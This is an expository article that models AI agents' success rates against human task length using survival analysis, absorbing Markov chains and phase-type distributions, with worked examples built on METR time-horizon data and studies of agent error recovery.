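# Absorbing Markov chains and phase-type distributions as models of agent success against task length

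## Success curves, failure rates and Markov chains

An absorbing Markov chain is a model of something that moves at random among a fixed set of states until it enters one it can never leave. Reliability engineers use such chains for machines that wear, get repaired and eventually break for good. The distribution of the time until the chain enters that final state is called a phase-type distribution. Researchers now apply the same models to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by repeatedly choosing an action, running it with software tools and reading the result.

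Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. The models are meant to explain how fast success falls with task length, and to determine whether the shape of that decline is evidence of how agents go wrong.

### Measuring a success curve

A success curve gives the probability that a particular agent succeeds at a task, as a function of the task's length. Length here means human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. The research organisation METR publishes such measurements on a regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warns against reading human time as the agent's running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

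Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from choices that take about a second, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, to projects of around 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each agent then tried each task about eight times. The researchers scored every attempt as a pass or a fail, using a threshold near human performance for tasks with graded scores, so partial progress on a hard project usually scored zero.

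For each agent they then fitted a logistic curve to the passes and fails:

P(success) = σ(β · (log T50 − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the task length, and T50 and β are fitted parameters. At t = T50 the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, while β sets how steeply the curve falls. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the q-horizon for any probability q as the task length at which the success curve equals q, provided the curve keeps falling as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 study, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

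These figures are less certain than they look. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the task lengths in METR's later suite of 228 tasks are expert judgements, because usable human timings were missing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. Fitting choices also affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

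The curve is least reliable at its two ends. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could swing the result. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that METR's November 2026 update adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer.

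### Survival and hazard

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until some event, supplies the vocabulary. Suppose a run consists of steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that failure is final once it happens. The survival function S(n) is the probability that failure has not happened by the end of step n. The hazard rate hᵢ is the chance of failing at step i, given no failure before it. A run that survives n steps has to get past each one in turn, so

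S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ) = ∏ (1 − hᵢ).

With hazards of 10%, 5% and 2% on the first three steps, S(3) = 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 84%. The chance that a new run fails at step 3 is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.02, or about 1.7%, which is a little below the 2% hazard because some runs fail before reaching that step.

The product is the chain rule of probability, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, so it holds however strongly the steps depend on one another. That dependence is reflected in hᵢ, which is an average over all runs that reach step i, regardless of what happened earlier in them.

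When time runs continuously, the hazard becomes a rate:

λ(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), and conversely S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du).

For a short interval dt, λ(t)·dt is approximately the chance of failing within it, given survival to t.

Applying these models to agents means treating the success curve as a survival function, with human time on the axis. Success on a two-hour task then means that the agent did not fail during two human-hours' worth of work. This is a fairly strong assumption. Each attempt yields only a pass or fail, with no record of the human-minute at which the agent failed, and the points on the curve at ten minutes and two hours come from different tasks. A "falling hazard" in such data is therefore a comparison between shorter and longer tasks, and may or may not describe what happens within a run.

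### The constant-hazard curve

The simplest case is a hazard that never changes. If λ(t) = λ throughout, then S(t) = e^(−λt). Setting S(T50) = ½ gives λ = ln 2 / T50, and so

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

A single number, T50, determines the whole curve, as the half-life does in radioactive decay. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents in METR's data roughly follow this curve, although reanalyses in 2026 point to a falling hazard.

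Every other horizon follows from the half-life. The length at which success equals q is T50 · ln q / ln ½, which gives these values for an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon:

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of T50 | If T50 is 59 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 118 minutes |
| 50% | 1 | 59 minutes |
| 80% | 0.322 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 51 seconds |
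| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 5 seconds |

The measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the predicted one was 19, a difference Ord considers within the noise. The lower rows are extrapolations to a range for which METR declines to publish a figure.

Two properties help in judging whether the model is plausible. Doubling a task's length squares the success probability, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The curve is also memoryless, so an agent that has worked for three hours without failing is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was at the start. Ord calls this surprising for something that reasons.

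Under a constant hazard, cutting the hazard by a factor k lengthens every horizon by a factor k. The web version of the essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), incorrectly extends this rule to any survival curve. Dividing a hazard by k at all times turns S(t) into S(t)^(1/k), which is a horizontal stretch by k only if the hazard is constant. For example, the curve S(t) = 1/(1 + t/T50) has the falling hazard 1/(T50 + t). Halving this hazard triples the 50% horizon but multiplies the 80% horizon by 2.25. Converting a trend in horizons into a trend in failure rates therefore requires knowing the shape of the curve.

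### Markov chains

A Markov chain has a list of states and moves among them step by step. The probability of each move depends only on the current state, not on how the chain got there. A transition matrix P holds these probabilities, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state, so every row sums to 1. An absorbing state is one that the chain never leaves. A transient state is one that the chain may visit repeatedly but eventually leaves for good.

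The smallest useful example has two states:

| From / to | Working | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Working** | 1 − h | h |
| **Failed** | 0 | 1 |

"Working" is transient (for any h above zero) and "Failed" is absorbing. The n-th power Pⁿ gives the probabilities of moving between states in n steps. Its top-left entry is (1 − h)ⁿ, the chance that a run starting in Working is still there after n steps. This geometric curve is the step-by-step version of the constant-hazard curve. If each step stands for one human-minute and h = 1 − 2^(−1/T50), the two curves agree at every whole minute. A 59-minute half-life corresponds to a hazard of about 1.2% per minute.

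In this chain, a task of length n succeeds if the run has not been absorbed by step n. Some models of agents add a second absorbing state for success. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), for example, each run continues until it reaches either success or fatal failure. This suits logs of real runs, where the number of steps isn't fixed in advance. A single absorbing state is more natural for plotting success against task length.

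### Why pⁿ is only a baseline

With p = 1 − h, the geometric curve becomes pⁿ, the probability of getting n independent steps right in a row. The usual back-of-envelope argument about long tasks uses this formula. Wang and colleagues calculate that the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps when p = 0.99, and at 693 steps when p = 0.999. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that every error is fatal and every step is equally risky, and evidence from agents contradicts both assumptions.

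Agents repair many of their own errors. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, therefore distinguishes an error, which is a problematic step, from a failure, which is the final outcome of a run. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents using computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors without help, taking a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from all their errors and 20.6% of runs where they recovered from none. Task difficulty may explain some of that gap, since easier tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely. Still, about a fifth of the runs with no recovery succeeded.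 If p is the chance of an error-free step, pⁿ doesn't allow for these successes, because it treats any run with an error as a failure.

Uncorrected errors can make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests this by giving models the plan and knowledge they need, so that they only have to execute. Models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models were just as prone to this, but letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect. Because the experimenters inserted the errors, this is evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. Most of the other evidence is observational. For example, Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4: its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks could produce the same pattern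 even if failed edits don't cause later failures.

An error can also occur long before it becomes visible. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. If the hazard depends on whether such an error is present, a single number h cannot describe it. The chain needs at least one more state between Working and Failed, for runs that contain an error the agent could still repair.

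Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each task, repeated attempts would usually give mixed results; six independent attempts would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, while a standard fit that treats runs as independent given task length predicts about 60%.

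These departures from pⁿ can pull the curve in opposite directions. When errors make later errors more likely, the hazard rises as a run goes on, whereas a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the pooled hazard fall. The two effects could roughly cancel, leaving a hazard that looks constant. A recurring question in this subject is therefore how much we can infer about a process from the shape of its success curve.

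Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 1% per step on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half. The pooled hazard on the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so they make up only 13% of the surviving runs, and the pooled hazard is down to 2.2%. A second agent might find all tasks equally hard but become steadily safer as it works, with its hazard falling along the same path. The two agents would have identical success curves. Running each agent several times on the same tasks would distinguish them, because only the first would do consistently better on some tasks than on others of equal length.

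## Building an absorbing chain for an agent run and computing its results

The smallest chain that allows for repair has three states, and Wang and colleagues sketch one in an appendix. An agent is clean when its work contains no unrepaired error, contaminated when its work contains an error it could still repair, and failed when the damage is irreversible. At each step a clean agent makes an error with probability q. A contaminated agent repairs its error with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

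| From / to | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| **Contaminated** | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| **Failed** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues set q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, and vary r. They call these parameters illustrative and did not estimate them from real runs. The examples below compare r = 0, where the agent never repairs anything, with r = 0.25.

The transient matrix Q is the table without the Failed row and column. With r = 0.25, its rows are (0.97, 0.03) and (0.25, 0.70). A row vector α gives the probabilities of starting in each transient state, so α = (1, 0) for an agent that starts clean.

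Anyone building such a chain has to decide which outcomes are absorbing, which of the other states count as success when the task ends, and what one step represents. These decisions can change the shape of the success curve even when the error rates stay the same.

### Which outcomes are absorbing

Suppose first that only failure is absorbing. With the transient states listed first, the full transition matrix has the block form

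P = [Q R; 0 I],

where the semicolon separates the rows, R holds the probabilities of moving from transient to absorbing states, and I is an identity matrix. The chain cannot come back from an absorbing state, so the top-left block of Pⁿ is simply Qⁿ. Its entries are the probabilities of being in each transient state after n steps, for each starting state. Adding them up for the chosen start gives the survival function:

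S(n) = αQⁿ**1**,

where **1** is a column of ones. In the running example, αQ = (0.97, 0.03). These numbers sum to 1 because a clean agent cannot fail in a single step. After two steps with r = 0.25 the vector is (0.9484, 0.0501), and the missing 0.0015 is the chance of making an error and then failing, 0.03 × 0.05.

It can be hard to tell when a run has failed for good. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A modeller could date the failure to the renaming, to the misdirected message or to the end of the run. If the agent might still have noticed its mistake while waiting, the wait belongs in the contaminated state, with a very small r. The slowest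 repair that Duan and colleagues recorded took 78 steps, so an error that is still open when a log ends is not proof of absorption.

If success is absorbing too, R has a column of success exits, R⊕, and a column of failure exits, R⊖. The chance of succeeding at exactly step t + 1 is αQᵗR⊕, since the run must spend t steps among the transient states and then exit. Summing over all t gives

P(eventual success) = α(I + Q + Q² + …)R⊕ = αNR⊕.

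The sum in brackets is the fundamental matrix N. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* proves that it converges. If every transient state has a route to absorption within m steps, there is some p below 1 such that a run survives m steps with probability at most p, 2m steps with probability at most p², and so on, so Qⁿ shrinks to zero. Multiplying I + Q + … + Qⁿ by I − Q leaves I − Qⁿ⁺¹, which tends to I. Hence

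N = (I − Q)⁻¹.

Stopping the sum after d terms gives the chance of success within a budget of d steps, α(I − Qᵈ)NR⊕.

To see how the two set-ups differ, let a clean agent in the running example finish its task with probability g = 0.01 at each step, which leaves a 0.96 chance of staying clean. With r = 0.25, the results are:

| Steps | Only failure absorbing: survival on a task of this length | Success and failure absorbing: success within this budget |
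|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.67 |

The survival column compares tasks of different lengths, and longer tasks give the agent more chances to fail. The budget column can only rise, because each row gives the agent more time to finish the same kind of task.

The term "reliability decay curve" refers to two different quantities. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) introduced it in *Beyond pass@1* as the probability that several repeated attempts all succeed, plotted against how long the task takes a person. In their experiments with ten open-weight models, average success on a single attempt fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the same term for the probability of success within d steps, which rises with d, so it would be a mistake to plot the two curves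 together.

A chain with both outcomes absorbing can still produce a falling success curve if g depends on the task. With r = 0.25, the probability of eventual success is g/(g + 0.005). If g falls in proportion to task length, say g = 1/L for a task that takes L clean steps on average, this becomes 1/(1 + L/200). This is the falling-hazard curve from the previous section, with a 50% horizon at L = 200. The error, repair and failure rates are the same for every task. The decline is slow because the chain can finish at a random moment, so some runs on a "long" task end early by chance before anything goes wrong. Most real tasks involve a roughly fixed amount of work, which is a reason to fix the length and make only failure absorbing.

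Several absorbing states are more useful when the causes of failure matter. *Multi-Absorbing Phase-Type Distributions for Right-Censored Competing Risks Data* (2026) treats absorbing states as competing risks, as medical statisticians treat causes of death, and recovers the ordinary phase-type distribution when there is only one such state. By contrast, *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) uses "Verified" as the final absorbing state in its model of a language model that keeps revising its output until a formal verifier accepts it. If no other state is absorbing, success is eventually certain, and the chain can be used only to study how long it takes.

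### Which final states count as success

The survival formula counts a run as a success if the agent has avoided irreversible failure, even when the finished work still contains an error. A test suite may be less forgiving. To allow for this, give each transient state a weight: the probability that a run ending there passes. With these weights in a column w, success on an n-step task is

αQⁿw.

Setting w = (1, 1) gives the survival function, while w = (1, 0) counts only runs that end clean. With r = 0.25, the probability of surviving 100 steps is 0.64 and the probability of finishing them clean is 0.58. With r = 0, these probabilities are 0.11 and 0.05. The 0.05 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, rounded, so the pⁿ baseline is the special case of this model in which the agent repairs nothing and the grader accepts no leftover errors.

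Real graders probably fall between these extremes. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 18.0% of tasks when they repaired only some of their errors, about the same as when they repaired none, so a weight of about 0.2 is a reasonable first guess for the contaminated state. The weight for the clean state should also be below 1, since agents often failed even after repairing every error.

Unlike the survival probability, the success probability αQⁿw can rise with n. Suppose an agent takes over work that already contains an error, so α = (0, 1), and must finish with no errors. With r = 0.25, its chance of success is zero at the start and 0.25 after one step. It peaks at 0.73 around step 11 and falls to 0.49 by step 100. Up to that peak, longer tasks are easier because they leave time for the repair. A coding agent that alternated between edits that break the tests and edits that fix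 them would have a jagged success curve, because the result would depend on which kind of edit came last.

A curve that rises anywhere isn't a survival function and has no ordinary hazard rate. The takeover curve also crosses one half twice, rising at step 3 and falling just after step 96, so it has no single 50% horizon. A curve cannot rise from any starting state if every entry of Qw is no larger than the matching entry of w, because then αQⁿ⁺¹w = αQⁿ(Qw) ≤ αQⁿw. Weights of (1, 1) always satisfy this condition. Weights of (1, 0) do not when r is above zero, although the curve in the running example still falls if the agent starts clean.

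### Matching the chain's clock to task length

Success curves plot success against the time a task takes a person, whereas the chains above count the agent's steps. The number of steps per minute of human time varies with the type of task. Khanal and colleagues estimated that a correct solution needs 4 to 8 tool calls for document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes, and 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same human length.

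The number of steps in a run also depends on how well the run goes. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into an eighty-operation one. If a modeller measured task length by the steps in observed runs, the measure would include steps caused by the agent's errors.

Counting completed units of work avoids this. Divide the task into L units, for example one human-minute each, and split the transient matrix in two. D₀ holds the probabilities of moves that complete no unit, and D₁ holds those of moves that complete one, so D₀ + D₁ = Q. To finish its next unit on move k + 1, the agent makes k moves from D₀ and then one from D₁. Summing over every possible k gives

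B = (I + D₀ + D₀² + …)D₁ = (I − D₀)⁻¹D₁.

The entry of B in row i and column j is the probability that an agent starting a unit in state i completes it without failing and is then in state j. The sum converges provided the agent cannot go on forever without either completing a unit or failing. Success on a task of L units is then

αBᴸ**1**,

with w in place of **1** if the final state matters. The running time can vary from one attempt to the next, but L stays fixed.

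In the running example, suppose the agent completes a unit whenever it is clean and stays clean, and makes no progress while contaminated. With r = 0.25, a clean agent completes its unit at once with probability 0.97. Otherwise it makes an error, which it eventually repairs with probability r/(r + b) = 5/6 before trying again. Its overall chance of getting through the unit is therefore

0.97 / (1 − 0.03 × 5/6) = 0.9949.

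The agent spends about 1.13 steps on each unit, counting repairs. Its chance of completing 100 units is 0.9949¹⁰⁰, or 0.60.

This curve is exactly geometric, although the chain has two transient states and its hazard per step is not constant. The agent is always clean when it completes a unit, so every unit starts from the same state. A constant hazard against task length therefore doesn't imply that every step is equally risky. We would also expect a constant hazard from an agent that must pass a reliable check before moving on, however messy its work between checks.

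Now suppose the agent can also complete a unit while remaining contaminated, as it might when writing more code on top of an unnoticed bug. Errors then carry over from one unit to the next. The hazard starts at 0.15% on the first unit and rises towards 0.48%. Survival over 100 units is 0.62, close to the earlier figure, but the survival curve is no longer geometric.

The same split is standard in continuous time. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis, uses it to model demand arriving at a factory, where the states seen at successive arrivals form a discrete Markov chain. Hautphenne, Massaro and Turner (2017), in *Fitting Markovian binary trees using global and individual demographic data*, add death as an absorbing state and apply the model to people and to the Chatham Island black robin, a threatened bird. Their D₀ contains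 the rates of unseen changes in an individual's condition, and their D₁ contains the birth rates. An agent that completes L units before failing corresponds to a bird that has L young before it dies. In continuous time the diagonal of D₀ is negative, and the per-unit matrix becomes (−D₀)⁻¹D₁.

Using B assumes that a human-minute is the same sort of unit in every task, but Khanal and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A model covering both domains would need separate matrices.

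### How long a run lasts

When failure is the only absorbing state, N also gives the expected time to failure. The probability of being in state j after t steps is an entry of Qᵗ, and N sums these over all t. Each entry of N is therefore the expected number of visits to one transient state from a given start, counting the starting step itself. Adding across the rows gives the expected number of steps to absorption from each state:

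m = N**1**.

The variance follows from looking one step ahead. The total time T equals 1 plus whatever time remains after the first step, so the vector s of expected values of T² satisfies s = **1** + 2Qm + Qs. Since m = **1** + Qm, this gives s = 2Nm − m, and

variance = 2Nm − m − m²,

with the square taken entry by entry.

For the clean/contaminated/failed chain, N can be written out in full:

N = (1/qb) · [r + b, q; r, q].

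Starting clean, the mean life is the sum of the first row, (q + r + b)/(qb).

| Starting clean, with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 | r = 0 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clean steps | 33 | 200 |
| Expected contaminated steps | 20 | 20 |
| Mean life | 53 | 220 |
| Standard deviation | 38 | 216 |
| Survival falls to one half at about | 44 | 153 |
| Survival at 100 steps | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Each contaminated step carries a 5% risk of failure and each run fails exactly once, so the agent spends an average of 1/0.05 = 20 steps contaminated, whether or not it can repair errors. Repair delays failure by adding clean steps between the contaminated ones.

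The mean is a poor estimate of the 50% horizon. With r = 0.25, half of all runs have failed by about step 153, but the mean is 220 because a minority of runs last far longer than the rest.

N also helps predict the effect of a small change to the agent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the first-order change in eventual success when Q changes by a small matrix Δ as αNΔNR⊕. The corresponding change in mean life is αNΔN**1**. For example, if r rises from 0.25 to 0.26, the agent has an extra 0.01 chance of a repair on each visit to the contaminated state. It makes 20 such visits on average, and its expected life is 33 steps longer from the clean state than from the contaminated one. Multiplying these three numbers gives a predicted gain of 6.7 steps.

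Wang and colleagues conclude from this chain that long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate r, but this conclusion reflects which parameter they varied. Starting from r = 0.25, doubling r raises survival at 100 steps from 0.64 to 0.77, while halving either the error rate q or the failure rate b raises it to 0.79. The model shows that going from no repair to some repair greatly improves survival, but it gives no reason to prefer better repair over fewer errors once an agent can fix most of its errors.

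Their value for r may also be too high. At r = 0.25 the agent eventually repairs 83% of its errors, whereas Duan and colleagues observed 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. If the total rate of leaving the contaminated state stays at 0.30 but the repair share matches the desktop figure, then r = 0.16 and b = 0.14, and survival at 100 steps drops to 0.29. This calculation overstates failure because it treats every unrepaired error as a failure, and q is still invented. But it shows how much the survival estimate can change across plausible values of r and b.

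### Adding states when the assumptions fail

All these formulas assume that the next move depends only on the current state. In the running example, a contaminated agent with r = 0.25 has the same 0.30 chance of leaving that state at every step, however long it has been there. Successful repairs then take a median of two steps, which matches what Duan and colleagues found on desktop tasks. But they also found one repair that took 78 steps among 600 timed desktop repairs. Under the model, the chance of a successful repair taking at least that long is about one in a trillion, so a single contaminated state cannot fit both the typical repair and the slowest ones.

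The natural fix is to split it. Suppose four-fifths of errors are obvious, with a repair rate of 0.31, and the rest are hidden, with a repair rate of 0.01. Both kinds lead to failure at the same rate as before, b = 0.05. The transient matrix now has three rows:

| From / to | Clean | Obvious error | Hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 0.97 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| **Obvious error** | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0 |
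| **Hidden error** | 0.01 | 0 | 0.94 |

The average repair rate across new errors is still 0.25, but the mean life falls from 220 steps to 140. Fitting one average rate to a mixture of easy and hard errors would therefore overestimate the agent's mean life.

Earlier events in a run may matter too. Duan and colleagues found that after repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. However, the agents had already managed to fix the earlier error, so the same-type group may contain more of the errors that agents find easy. Splitting the contaminated state by error type would capture these differences in difficulty. To capture learning, the chain would need a separate clean state for an agent that has already made a repair.

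More generally, if the next move depends on both the current and previous states, each pair of states can be treated as a single state in a larger chain. The same formulas apply, but m transient states become as many as m², and the number of probabilities to estimate grows quickly. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes a test for this dependence and recommends models with hidden states or more flexible waiting times when a simple chain does not fit.

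The formulas also assume that the rates stay the same throughout a run. If they change at known points, the product of the per-step matrices, Q₁Q₂…Qₙ, replaces Qⁿ, and the closed form for N no longer applies. For example, if q doubles to 0.06 after step 50 while r stays at 0.25, survival at 100 steps is 0.53 instead of 0.64. Extra states work better when the change comes at an unpredictable moment, such as when an agent's accumulated notes and tool outputs start to degrade its performance. The chain can have one clean and one contaminated state before the change and another pair after it, with some probability of crossing over at each step. Q is then a fixed matrix again, with four transient states.

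Finally, a single chain for tasks of all lengths implies that long and short tasks begin in the same way. Khanal and colleagues measured how often runs ended before the agent had completed the first subtask. Between the shortest and longest tasks, this share rose from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3 and from 1% to 25% for GLM-4.5 Air. They interpret the increase as a sign that errors at different steps are correlated, but it may have a simpler cause. Their tasks have three to six subtasks regardless of length, so the first subtask of a two-hour job is usually bigger, and it may also be harder. Counting in units of work would correct for size. Accounting for differences in difficulty requires separate copies of the states for different kinds of task, with α giving the share of each kind. The earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks is the simplest such chain, with two unconnected working states, hazards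 of 1% and 10%, and α = (½, ½).

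## Phase-type distributions: which chain gives which curve

A chain with known states and probabilities has one survival curve. People studying agent data have the reverse problem, which is to work out which chains could have produced a given curve. The theory of phase-type distributions, whose "phases" are the chain's transient states, covers much of this problem. Marcel Neuts introduced these distributions in 1975 to study queues, as He, Horváth and colleagues note in *Moment Bounds of PH Distributions with Infinite or Finite Support*. Neuts developed the theory in a 1981 book, *Matrix-Geometric Solutions in Stochastic Models*.

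### Definition and formulas

A start vector α, a transient matrix Q and an exit vector R of absorption chances together specify a discrete phase-type distribution. With one absorbing state, R is whatever the rows of Q leave over, so R = **1** − Q**1**, which is (0, 0.05) in the running example. If T is the step at which absorption happens, then

P(T = n) = αQⁿ⁻¹R and S(n) = αQⁿ**1**.

Horváth (2003), in *Approximating non-Markovian Behaviour by Markovian Models*, gives both formulas. The moments come from the fundamental matrix N:

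E[T(T − 1)…(T − k + 1)] = k! αQᵏ⁻¹Nᵏ**1**.

The cases k = 1 and k = 2 lead back to the earlier formulas for the mean and variance.

The continuous version replaces probabilities per step with rates per unit of time. A matrix A holds the rates of moving between transient states. Its diagonal entries are negative, and each equals minus the total rate of leaving that state. The exit rates are then a = −A**1**. Pulungan (2009), in *Reduction of Acyclic Phase-Type Representations*, gives the survival function, density and moments:

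S(t) = αe^(At)**1**, f(t) = αe^(At)a and E[Tᵏ] = k! α(−A)⁻ᵏ**1**,

where e^(At) means the sum I + At + (At)²/2! + (At)³/3! + … . The inverse (−A)⁻¹ plays the part of N, and its entries are expected times spent in each state.

Setting A = Q − I turns a discrete chain into a continuous one that moves at random times, on average once per unit of time. For the running example with r = 0.25, the mean life stays at 220 and the standard deviation rises only from 216 to 217. The choice between discrete and continuous time therefore matters little for runs of this length, but it does matter for very sharp curves.

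### Combining chains

Phase-type distributions are convenient for modelling because combining two of them usually gives another. Suppose one chain has start vector α, transient matrix Q and exit vector R, and a second, independent chain has β and Q′. Pulungan lists the continuous versions of the following operations, and the discrete versions work the same way.

- **Sum.** The second chain starts when the first is absorbed, as when a backup agent takes over from one that has failed. The combined matrix is [Q Rβ; 0 Q′].
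- **Mixture.** Each run follows the first chain with probability p and the second otherwise. The matrix is [Q 0; 0 Q′] and the start vector is (pα, (1 − p)β).
- **Minimum.** Both chains run at once and the first absorption ends the run. This suits an agent with two independent ways of failing. The states are pairs, one from each chain, so chains with m and n states give one with mn.
- **Maximum.** The run ends only when both chains have been absorbed. This takes mn + m + n states.

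Two copies of the running example show the effect of the last two operations. Each agent survives 100 steps with probability 0.64. If a job needs both agents to survive, it succeeds with probability 0.64², or 0.41. If one survivor is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.36², or 0.87. Both figures assume that the agents fail independently, which is doubtful for two copies of one model working on the same task.

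Pulungan also cites a theorem that every phase-type distribution can be built from exponential distributions and instant absorption using only sums, mixtures and random restarts. In a random restart, a chain about to be absorbed may instead go back to its start. In the diagram of states, the three operations correspond to series, parallel branches and loops. Sums and mixtures alone give exactly the distributions that a chain without loops can produce.

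Phase-type distributions can also approximate any distribution on the positive numbers as closely as one likes. If a chain passes through n stages in series, each ending at rate n/c, the total time has an Erlang distribution with mean c and standard deviation c/√n, so with many stages it is almost fixed at c. A mixture of these nearly fixed times, with different values of c, can approximate any histogram. *Inhomogeneous phase-type distributions and heavy tails* (2018) describes mixtures of Erlangs as the simplest subclass that can approximate any distribution in this way. The approximation may not hold in the far tail, which for a finite chain is always eventually exponential, as *matrixdist* (2021) points out.

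With enough states, a phase-type curve will match almost any success data, including data from a process that has no such states, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for the chain. A fit is informative when the chain is small, or when its states correspond to something an observer could check in the logs.

### How structure determines the hazard

A short formula connects the diagram of a chain to the shape of its hazard. The hazard at step n + 1 is

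hₙ₊₁ = αQⁿR / αQⁿ**1**.

The denominator is the fraction of runs still going, and the numerator weights the runs in each state by that state's exit chance. The hazard is therefore the average exit chance over the surviving runs, as Technion's *Hazard-rate representation for Phase-Type distributions* shows for continuous time. Each state's exit chance is fixed, so the hazard changes only when the mix of states among the survivors shifts, and it always stays between the smallest and largest exit chances.

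**Equal exit chances.** If every transient state has the same exit chance h, the survival curve doesn't depend on where the chain starts or how it moves among those states. Each row of Q sums to 1 − h, so Q**1** = (1 − h)**1**, and applying this n times gives S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ. For example, if reading, writing and testing each carry a 1% risk of fatal error per step, an agent's survival curve is the same as that of a chain with one working state, however the agent moves between them. Pulungan gives a continuous example with two states. Both lead to absorption at rate 2, and the first also leads to the second at rate 1. Whichever state the chain starts in, its lifetime is exponential with rate 2.

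**States in series.** Suppose an agent can tolerate two errors but fails on the third, makes an error with probability 0.03 at each step and never repairs one. It cannot fail on the first two steps. After that, a growing share of the surviving runs already have two errors, so the hazard climbs towards 3%, reaching 0.9% by step 50 and 1.6% by step 100. Reliability engineers use the same structure to model wear. In *Phase-type distributions for failure times*, movement through successive phases represents the ageing of a component.

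**Parallel branches.** Now suppose half of all runs fail at a constant 1% per step and the other half at 20%. As with the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks, the pooled hazard falls as the fragile runs drop out, from 10.5% at first to 3.4% by step 10 and 1.3% by step 20, on its way to 1%. In any such pool the hazard h drops at each step by

V / (1 − h),

where V is the variance of the failure chance across surviving runs. On the first step V = 0.095², which gives a drop of one percentage point. A variance is never negative, so constant but unequal risks cannot produce a rising pooled hazard.

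The branches could also be good and bad plans that an agent picks at random on the same task. Credit ratings are a similar case. Surya (2018), in *Distributional Properties of the Mixture of Continuous-Time Absorbing Markov Chains*, describes earlier work which found that firms with the same credit rating move to other ratings at different speeds. A firm's past ratings are evidence of which kind of firm it is, so they help predict its next move, and the rating process is therefore not Markov.

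**Loops and starting points.** The hazard can fall even when all runs are of the same kind. Death rates after a heart attack are very high at first and then drop sharply. One explanation is that the frailest patients die first. *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate* (Aalen and Gjessing, 2001) offers another, in which every patient starts in a critical state next to death and survivors tend to move away from it. In the running example, if the agent starts contaminated and r = 0.25, the hazard falls from 5% towards 0.46% as surviving runs repair the initial error.

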